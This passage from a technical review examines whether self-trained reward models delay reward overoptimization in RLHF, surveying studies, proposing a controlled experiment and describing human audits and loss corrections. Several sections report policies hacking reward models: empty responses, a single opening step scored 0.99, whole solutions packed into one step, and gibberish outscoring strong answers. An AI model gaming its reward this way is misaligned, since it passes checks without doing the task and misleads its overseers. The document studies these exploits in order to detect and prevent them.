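This is mild evidence against pseudo-labels. Only the first row averages several runs. RLP's 5.8-point deficit there is about one standard error, given three seeds and a standard deviation of 9.7 points for RLP. The summarization policies also trained on 300,000 samples with the frozen model but only 200,000 with RLP. Shorter training doesn't necessarily hurt, though, because the reweighting method also used 200,000 samples and beat both.

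The experiment also does not reproduce RLP exactly. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code and wrote their own, which required agreement among four of ten samples instead of five. Their code also picked a random output from the largest group as the preferred output, while the original picks the one with the highest score. Neither version labels pairs by the reward model's confidence, so the result may not apply to methods that do.

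The same experiments show that a study could easily credit retraining with a gain that came from changing the KL penalty. After each retraining, the reweighting method also changes the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single run on summaries, ordinary training reached a win rate of 59.6%. Changing the penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with one retraining reached 68.6%. Most of the gain at that stage therefore didn't require a new reward model, although a second retraining raised the win rate to 71.7%.

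*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes a form of self-labeling aimed directly at overoptimization. Its example has three possible outputs with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first output with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that single comparison has a 27% chance of favoring the wrong output. If it does, fitting the data fully gives the third output an infinitely higher score than the first, and the policy learns to produce the third output, whose true reward is 0.

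Their remedy is to move each human label toward the model's own prediction as training goes on. The model learns from pairs that appear often before their labels change much, but a pair that appears once has little influence. Limiting the influence of rare pairs could prevent some exploits, but the method relabels only pairs that people have already compared. It adds no policy samples, so it can't correct errors on kinds of output that the human data lack.

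### How much the other evidence says about the peak

Most studies of self-trained reward models have used measures other than a gold-reward curve. The table orders these measures roughly from least to most informative about the peak in gold reward.

| Measure | Examples | What it shows about the gold peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark accuracy | SSRM, SAVE, *ConsistRM* | Almost nothing, since no policy optimizes the score |
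| Best-of-N win rate | West-of-N | One point on the curve, at a low KL divergence |
| Policy win rate under a separate judge | West-of-N, RLP, Mutual-Taught, SAVE | One or a few points, often without the KL divergence |
| True return in simulated control | SURF | A whole curve, but against training steps and for a simpler kind of reward |

#### Benchmark accuracy

Story-writing experiments give another reason to discount benchmark accuracy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models of various sizes as judges. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes provided the gold labels. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold labels more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the judges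 that answered immediately reached a higher peak gold rating.

In the clearest case, training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the gold labels from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained against the improved judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained against the original judge was at 542. Better accuracy raised the peak here but didn't prevent the fall, so we can't use the accuracy gains of self-trained reward models to predict when gold reward will start to decline.

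These results depend on a gold judge that agreed with 79% of the Reddit preferences and may be less reliable on optimized stories. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

#### Win rates

Pace and colleagues measured how well West-of-N's student chose among 64 samples. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of

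$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 3.2 at n = 64. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves go up to about 10, and reinforcement learning can go much further. A better win rate at 3.2 means that the student is more useful for mild optimization. It could come from a higher $\alpha$, a lower $\beta$ or both, and one point can't separate them.

Trained policies involve more optimization, but studies usually report their win rates only for one checkpoint or at the end of each round. Choosing the checkpoint by proxy reward, as Pace and colleagues did, can also favor policies that exploit the reward model. Mutual-Taught's longest run did show a peak, but no baseline with a frozen reward model ran for all four rounds, so it is unclear whether self-training delayed the peak.

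In an experiment on math problems, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) replaces the usual reward with the score from a critic, a model that predicts how well a response will turn out. Training the policy on the critic's continuous score raised accuracy on a 2026 math competition to 29.2%, above the peak from training with all the true labels, but accuracy later fell below that of training with true labels. Converting the critic's score to right or wrong avoided the decline and kept accuracy level with ordinary training throughout. Comparing only the best checkpoints would have favored the continuous score and missed its later decline.

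#### True return

The SURF experiments tracked true return throughout training, so a lasting decline would have been visible. But the curves don't show proxy reward or KL divergence, so a higher return might mean only that the policy learned faster from a better early reward model. The baseline, PEBBLE, also updated its reward model during training. SURF's advantage is therefore weak evidence that pseudo-labels delay overoptimization.

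### An unsupervised reward model that resisted hacking for longer

The most encouraging result comes from a related method, in which Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues trained a reward model to judge each step of a math solution without human labels (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026). They started with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general language model, and used the probabilities it gives to "+" and "−" after each step.

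Suppose a solution has four steps and the third might be the first wrong one. The method writes "+" after each of the first two steps and "−" after the third, then adds up the log probabilities the language model assigns to those three marks. A high total means this position is plausible under the language model. The method scores about 13 solutions together, so the earlier ones and their marks serve as examples for scoring the later ones. It then trains a copy of the language model, with a small number of added parameters, to predict positions that score well.

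Scoring solutions together created a new exploit, because the total could become very high if every solution had the same verdict, such as "no errors". Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the verdicts in a batch are at one of the two extremes (the first step is wrong, or no step is wrong). They also rewarded the model for staying uncertain during training.

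For comparison, they trained the same type of model on the same solutions with human labels for each step. When choosing the best of eight solutions, the unsupervised model had an average accuracy of 60.1% and the supervised one 60.0%. But the two behaved very differently once a policy trained against them. The table shows when the policy's responses collapsed, over 532 iterations and three runs per policy.

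| Policy | Human-supervised reward model | Unsupervised reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Around iteration 30 | Around iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before iteration 50 | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | After several hundred iterations | No collapse |

The policies also exploited the two reward models differently. With the supervised reward model, policies learned to write empty or nearly empty responses, which scored about 0.65. With the unsupervised one, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop. For example, when asked for the sum of the solutions to $|2n-7| = 3$, it explained that there were two cases to consider and stopped, and the reward model scored this response 0.99.

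Adding a reward for correct final answers on 10% of the problems didn't reliably help. In one run with the supervised reward model and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hacking began earlier.

To find out whether the labels or the training method caused the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another reward model with the same supervised method as the human-labeled model, but on labels from the unsupervised model. The empty responses disappeared, but the policy still hacked the reward, now by putting a complete solution into one long step. The solution in their example is correct, so this exploit may not reduce accuracy much. They conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the labels. They don't state when the hacking began with this reward model.

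#### How close is this to self-training?

It resembles self-training in that a language model provides labels for a copy of itself. But the solutions came from PRM800K, an existing dataset, not from the policy under training, and there was only one round, which started without human labels. Most importantly, it compares labels from a model with labels from people, whereas the question for self-training is whether a reward model that already has human labels improves when it adds its own.

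In the experiment with copied labels, the student's weaknesses resembled those of the model that labeled its data, and the policy again put its whole response into a single step. Similarly, if a reward model trained on human labels overrates empty responses, its student might too. Using a labeler with different weaknesses, as Gadetsky and colleagues did, seems more promising than having the supervised model label more data.

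Their results also don't show when gold reward peaks. The curves show response length, KL divergence and the reward model's own score, while true accuracy is reported only for selected checkpoints. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy averaged over three benchmarks was 47.3% at the end of training with the unsupervised reward model and 45.8% at the last saved checkpoint before collapse with the supervised one. This suggests a somewhat better policy as well as a later collapse, but accuracy could have peaked at another checkpoint.

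### What fresh gold labels achieve

The benefit of retraining on correct labels is a useful upper reference point for self-training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the full RLHF process four times. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled new pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. A 70-million-parameter proxy trained on the labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps. Nearly every setup had eight seeds.

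In the first round, gold reward collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence for every way of combining the preference data, as long as the policy restarted from its original version. Combining the data from all rounds worked best, but using only the newest 1,000 prompts also gave a large improvement over the first round. That reward model had no more data than the first one, so fresh labels for the policy's current outputs help even without more labels in total.

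Even with fresh labels, gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked badly, because policies that had already overoptimized rarely recovered. With that approach, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round.

Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing gains. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, their formula gives an extra gold reward of

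$$\beta\, d \log k$$

The second round adds $0.69\beta d$, while the fourth adds only $0.29\beta d$. The formula matches Wolf and colleagues' results only qualitatively, because it assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, and their best setup restarts the policy.

Self-training can supply the new outputs but not the gold labels. It would provide the benefit Wolf and colleagues measured only to the extent that its pseudo-labels agree with the gold labels on the policy's current outputs. The formula's assumption that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant is doubtful for the same reason, since each round of labels would come from a reward model that the policy has just been exploiting for thousands of steps.

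### The missing experiment

Wolf and colleagues' setup would be a good starting point because it is small and already produces a clear collapse with a frozen reward model. Each arm of the experiment should start from the same policy, labeled pairs and first reward model. These seven arms would separate the main explanations.

| Arm | What the reward model trains on after the first round | What it tests |
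| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | Nothing | The usual gold peak |
| Extra training | The original pairs, for as many updates as in self-training | Whether more training is enough |
| Self-training | The original pairs plus confident pseudo-labels for current policy samples | The method itself |
| Random labels | The same pairs as in self-training, labeled by coin flips | Whether the labels carry useful information |
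| Early samples | The original pairs plus pseudo-labels for the starting policy's samples | Whether the samples need to come from the changing policy |
| Reweighting | The original pairs, weighted toward the current policy | Whether fitting old labels to new outputs is enough |
| Gold labels | The same pairs as in self-training, labeled by the gold model | The most that correct labels could achieve |

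Training on random labels pushes the margins on new outputs toward zero, so the reward model's preferences between the policy's outputs become weaker. That might slow exploitation without teaching the model anything about quality. If self-training did no better than this control, there would be no evidence that its pseudo-labels carry information about quality.

Every arm should use the same KL penalty, measured from the same policy, because changing it alone produced a large gain for Ackermann and colleagues. Every arm should also restart the policy each round. Four rounds take 24,000 steps of policy training in total, so a fair comparison also needs an uninterrupted 24,000-step run of the frozen arm.

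Training should continue well beyond the point where the frozen model fails, perhaps to a KL divergence of 400. The gold model should score outputs on 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 steps, as Wolf and colleagues did, and the study should report results for every checkpoint. If gold reward is still rising at the end of a run, the study should report that the peak lies beyond the range tested.

Eight seeds might not be enough. If runs varied as much as Ackermann and colleagues found for RLP and the frozen model, the difference in win rate between two arms would have a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, and reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about 32 seeds. But those estimates of spread come from only three runs each, and sharing a starting point across arms should reduce the noise, so a pilot with eight seeds would be sensible.

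The experiment would take a modest amount of compute by current standards. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one A100 for four rounds of one run, plus 18 hours for gold scoring. At that rate, seven arms with eight seeds each would take roughly 3,000 A100-hours, and 32 seeds each would take about 12,000.

The gold model should also label the pseudo-labeled pairs in every round, with those labels hidden from the self-trained model. This would show how often the pseudo-labels are right at each level of confidence, and whether the most confident ones become less accurate as the policy finds exploits. A second gold model from a different family would help, since Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' errors may be correlated. An exploit that both the proxy and the gold model overrate would otherwise look like an improvement.

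## How much human labeling is still needed?

Self-training can reduce the number of human labels needed, by a factor of about four in SSRM's case. Developers can use a few hundred new human labels on the current policy's outputs to measure how often the pseudo-labels are wrong, identify the kinds of output where they are wrong, and correct the training loss. But more pseudo-labels can't replace these human labels, because people can disagree with the reward model that produces the pseudo-labels.

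### Auditing the accepted pairs

Suppose a confidence filter accepts 10,000 pairs of policy samples. Annotators label a random 200 of them and agree with the pseudo-label on 170. The estimated precision is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%. Halving the width of that interval would take about 800 labels in total. If the reward model's average confidence on these pairs was 0.95, the human labels show that it is overconfident, which could not be detected from its scores alone.

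Annotators make mistakes too. If they pick the wrong response at random on 10% of pairs, a precision of $p$ produces an agreement rate of $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$. An agreement rate of 85% then implies a precision of about 94%. Having two people label some of the same pairs gives a rough estimate of the annotators' error rate.

Annotators should judge each pair without seeing the pseudo-label. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between AI responses and then explained their choices. On 200 trials, the explanation page showed them the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. They noticed 9% of these swaps. Mistakes would be easier to notice in an audit that showed both responses side by side, which the explanation page didn't do, but annotators who only have to confirm a label may still approve wrong ones.

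#### Why a random audit can miss an exploit

If 0.5% of the accepted pairs contain a particular exploit, a random sample of 200 includes one such pair on average and has a 37% chance of including none. A single case would also be easy to overlook among 30 errors. An audit that finds no exploits rules out only that they make up more than about 1.5% of the accepted pairs, and the policy could make a rare exploit common by the next round.

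It helps to draw some of the human-labeled sample from pairs where exploits are more likely, such as those with very large margins or with outputs whose style has changed since the last round. Suppose exploits are 0.5% of all pairs and all of them are among the 2% with the largest margins. They make up a quarter of that group, so 20 labels from it would miss them all only 0.3% of the time. To estimate overall precision, the developer weights each group's precision by its share of the accepted pairs.

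Including a higher proportion of exploits in the audit may also help the annotators. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied the bias that arises when targets are extremely rare or common, using students' judgments of white blood cell images. This bias can carry over from individuals to a crowd, so adding annotators may not remove it.

### Correcting the loss

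*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates et al., 2023) uses a small set of true labels to correct an estimate based on many predictions. Suppose a reward model scores a new policy's answer higher than the old policy's in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, the model scores the new answer higher 61% of the time, but people prefer it only 49% of the time. The model overstates the new policy's win rate by 12 points on these pairs, so the corrected estimate is 60% minus 12 points, or 48%.

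If the model and annotators disagree on 20% of the pairs, the 95% confidence interval is 42% to 54%, compared with 42% to 56% from the human labels alone. The 10,000 predictions therefore add little precision when the model is wrong this often, but the correction prevents a serious mistake about whether the policy improved. Mutual-Taught could use such a check, since its stopping rule relies on the reward model's own win rates.

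The same idea works for a training loss. Let $U$ be a set of $N$ pairs with only pseudo-labels $\hat y$, and let $H$ be a set of $n$ pairs that also have human labels $y$. The corrected loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{U} \ell(\hat y) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{H} \ell(\hat y) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{H} \ell(y)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one pair with the given label. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, write the loss in this form. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, use a close variant in which the first average also includes the human-labeled examples.

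If the pairs in $U$ and $H$ come from the same distribution, the pseudo-label loss has the same expected value on both. The first two terms then cancel on average, however bad the pseudo-labels are, leaving the expected loss on human labels. The same confidence filter has to apply to both sets, or their distributions will differ. The base model also must not have trained on the labels in $H$. Otherwise its pseudo-labels would match them too often, and the correction would be too small.

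#### What the correction does to a reward model

For the Bradley-Terry loss, the last two terms cancel on every pair where the annotator agrees with the pseudo-label. On a pair where they disagree, let $m$ be the student's margin in favor of the pseudo-label's choice. The two terms then add

$$-\log\sigma(-m) + \log\sigma(m) = m$$

to the sum over $H$. After division by $n$, the correction pushes the margin on each contradicted pair down with a constant force of $1/n$. An ordinary pseudo-label, by contrast, pushes less and less as the model becomes more confident.

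Suppose all the pairs in the audit example are of one kind and have the same margin $m$. Annotators contradicted 15% of the pseudo-labels, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(m) + 0.15m$, which is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 0.85$, matching the audited precision. Simply mixing the 200 human labels with 10,000 pseudo-labels would give a confidence of 0.997. In the earlier example of a reward model that favors compliments, about half of the new labels would contradict it, and the corrected loss would reduce the weight on compliments to about zero.

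The pseudo-labels contribute nothing in this simple case, because the 200 human labels alone would give 0.85. They help only when pairs differ in many ways and the base model gets most of those differences right. *PPI++* therefore multiplies the pseudo-label terms by a weight chosen from the data, ranging from 0 (ignore the pseudo-labels) to 1 (use them fully).

Zhu and colleagues found that minimizing their corrected loss directly could make training unstable. One possible reason is that the added term has no lower limit, so a flexible model can keep reducing the loss by memorizing the contradicted examples. They started training with pseudo-labels only and then phased in the correction.

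When 20% of about 120,000 images had true labels, one network was 5.5 percentage points more accurate with the corrected loss than with ordinary self-training. On a set of 10,000 images, the advantage mostly disappeared. With 20% of them labeled, accuracy was 13.5% with the correction and 13.9% without it. So 200 human labels may be enough to audit a reward model but too few to correct its loss reliably.

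### Why old labels don't suffice

The original human comparisons are already available, but they are a poor choice for $H$ because the base model trained on them and they come from an earlier policy. Suppose the base model mislabels 5% of the old pairs and 15% of the current ones. In the one-kind example, the corrected loss would then settle at a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.85. An exploit absent from the old pairs would get no correction.

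Reweighting can help if the old policy sometimes produced the relevant outputs. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, multiply the correction for each human-labeled pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities of a response under the policies that wrote the pseudo-labeled and human-labeled pairs.

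These weights, which fresh labels don't need, can become extreme. If each of a response's 200 tokens is just 2% more likely under the new policy, the whole response is about 52 times as likely. A pair of such responses gets a weight of about 2,750, so a few old pairs can dominate the correction.

### Tests on preference data

Xia and colleagues tested the correction by training policies with DPO. In most tests, they reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI annotator, then restored the true labels for a random 20% of the pairs. In the last row of the table, a small language model provided the AI labels, and a larger one provided labels in place of people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The figures are win rates, and those for summaries and dialogue come from the lower of two sampling temperatures.

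| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected | All true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive movie reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue, reversed labels | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, small AI annotator | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The correction clearly beats treating all labels as equally reliable. But there is no baseline trained on only the 20% of pairs with true labels, which might have done nearly as well. The labels on the other 80% are right 60% of the time, so by the rule of thumb from the discussion of filters, they are only about as useful as correct labels for 3% of the dataset. The true labels also covered a random subset of the same pairs, so the DPO tests don't show whether reweighting works when the policy has changed.

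*DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators trained on synthetic preferences. The resulting models matched or exceeded models trained entirely on human labels. Both methods train a policy directly, so they don't show whether a corrected reward model would resist optimization for longer.

### Combining human and model labels at scale

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels to guide a much larger labeling effort. In the first stage, annotators check preference pairs with the help of search engines, code execution and language models. The developers train a reward model on pairs that language models have labeled, then test it on the human-checked pairs. For each pair it gets wrong, they retrieve up to eight similar unverified pairs. They retrieve fewer for a pair it gets right, for example, three if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.7. Language models label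 the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. The second stage used no new human labels and brought the total to 26 million pairs, drawn from a pool of 40 million. One of its filters used a separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. An existing label passed this filter only if that model agreed with it and either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage did too.

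Tests from the first round suggest that human checking mattered most. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who used the full set of guidelines and tools raised it by 3.2. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model.

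However, the pairs came from public datasets, not from a policy trained against the reward model. The 8-billion-parameter version is the reward model that scored gibberish above nearly all of GPT-5's answers in Zhang and colleagues' attack. Careful labels for existing responses evidently weren't enough for it to score outputs found by optimization correctly.

#### One model as policy and judge

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model to write answers and to judge them. On open-ended prompts, the model scores a group of its own answers, and those scores become the rewards. Lu and colleagues argue that self-generated rewards alone are not enough, because the model might exploit weaknesses in its own judgments, so they include preference data with known rankings in the same training batches.

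On the preference data, the reward is the share of response pairs the model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. If the model ranks four responses and gets five of the six pairs right, the reward is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The batches also include reasoning problems with checkable answers.

The combined policy and reward model scored 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for a separately trained reward model. It scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2 for a policy trained against the separate reward model. This shows that a model can judge its own outputs while continuing to learn from outside preferences. The comparison doesn't measure how much those preferences contributed, because both the combined model and the separate reward model learned from preference data.

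### Which samples should people label?

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, study this choice on math problems, using the majority among a language model's answers as the pseudo-label. They measure the value of a true label by how much it would change the training signal:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert$$

Here $A$ and $\tilde A$ list each answer's advantage under the true label and the pseudo-label, respectively. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

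If five of eight answers share a wrong result, two are correct and one is wrong in another way, $s$ is 5.3. If none of the eight is correct, $s$ is 2.8, because the true label gives every answer the same reward and leaves nothing to learn from comparing them. If the majority is right, $s$ is zero. A true label is therefore most useful when the model sometimes finds the right answer but usually gives a wrong one.

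Calculating $s$ requires the true answer, so the method, CARE, predicts $s$ with two small classifiers. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and CARE keeps the pseudo-labels with the highest estimates. For the other problems, the second classifier estimates how much a true label would help. CARE gets true labels for the problems where they would help most, according to these estimates, and drops the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks for models of three sizes.

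| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pseudo-labels only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% true, the rest pseudo-labels | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, 20% true | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Adding random true labels barely helped because the wrong pseudo-labels on the other problems still caused training to collapse. Training on the random 20% alone worked better. Even with problems chosen by the actual value of $s$, the largest model reached only 39.5% when all the other pseudo-labels stayed in. Much of CARE's advantage therefore seems to come from dropping doubtful pseudo-labels.

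Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, instead use their labels on easy problems. They started with 2,000 labeled easy problems and 18,000 unlabeled harder ones, and left the most uncertain pseudo-labels for later rounds. After three rounds, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3% on five math benchmarks, compared with 35.7% for ordinary supervised reinforcement learning. This may be a good way to build basic skill, but easy comparisons are unlikely to reveal an exploit that looks convincing as a result of optimization.

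A wrong label on a preference pair does more harm when the margin is large, so it is reasonable to prioritize pairs for human labeling by the margin times the probability that the pseudo-label is wrong. A pair with a margin of 0.4 and a 40% chance of error scores 0.16, while one with a margin of 4 and a 10% chance of error scores 0.40. This favors some pairs with very confident pseudo-labels, whereas many active learning methods choose the most uncertain pairs. The chance of error has to be estimated from outside the reward model, for example from audits of similar pairs.

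Labels chosen this way are not a random sample, so using them directly in the corrected loss would bias it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for AI evaluation assume the sampling scheme doesn't depend on earlier preferences, although newer extensions relax this assumption. The simplest solution is to keep a separate random sample for the audit and the correction.

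### A procedure for each round

The steps below need about 400 human labels per round, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 for summarization. The thresholds are judgment calls, and no published study appears to have tested the whole procedure on a self-trained reward model.

1. **Label current outputs.** Sample new pairs from the latest policy and apply the confidence filter. Ask annotators to label 200 random accepted pairs and another 100 from suspicious groups, without showing them the scores or pseudo-labels.
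2. **Decide whether to stop the round.** Don't train on the pseudo-labels if the lower end of the interval for precision is below 75%, or if the most confident labels are clearly less accurate than moderately confident ones. Go back to an earlier policy checkpoint or collect more human labels. A steady fall in precision across rounds is also a warning, since pseudo-label accuracy declined before training collapsed in Wang and colleagues' experiments.
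3. **Train the student.** Remove any group whose pseudo-labels are wrong more often than right, and add the human labels for that group. Use the corrected loss only if there are enough random human labels to keep it stable.
4. **Decide whether to discard the student.** Train a policy briefly against the student, then find 100 new pairs of its outputs that the student and base model rank differently. Keep the student only if annotators side with it on at least 59. A student no better than the base model would pass this test about 4% of the time. If it fails, discard its pseudo-labels too and return to the base model and the earlier policy.
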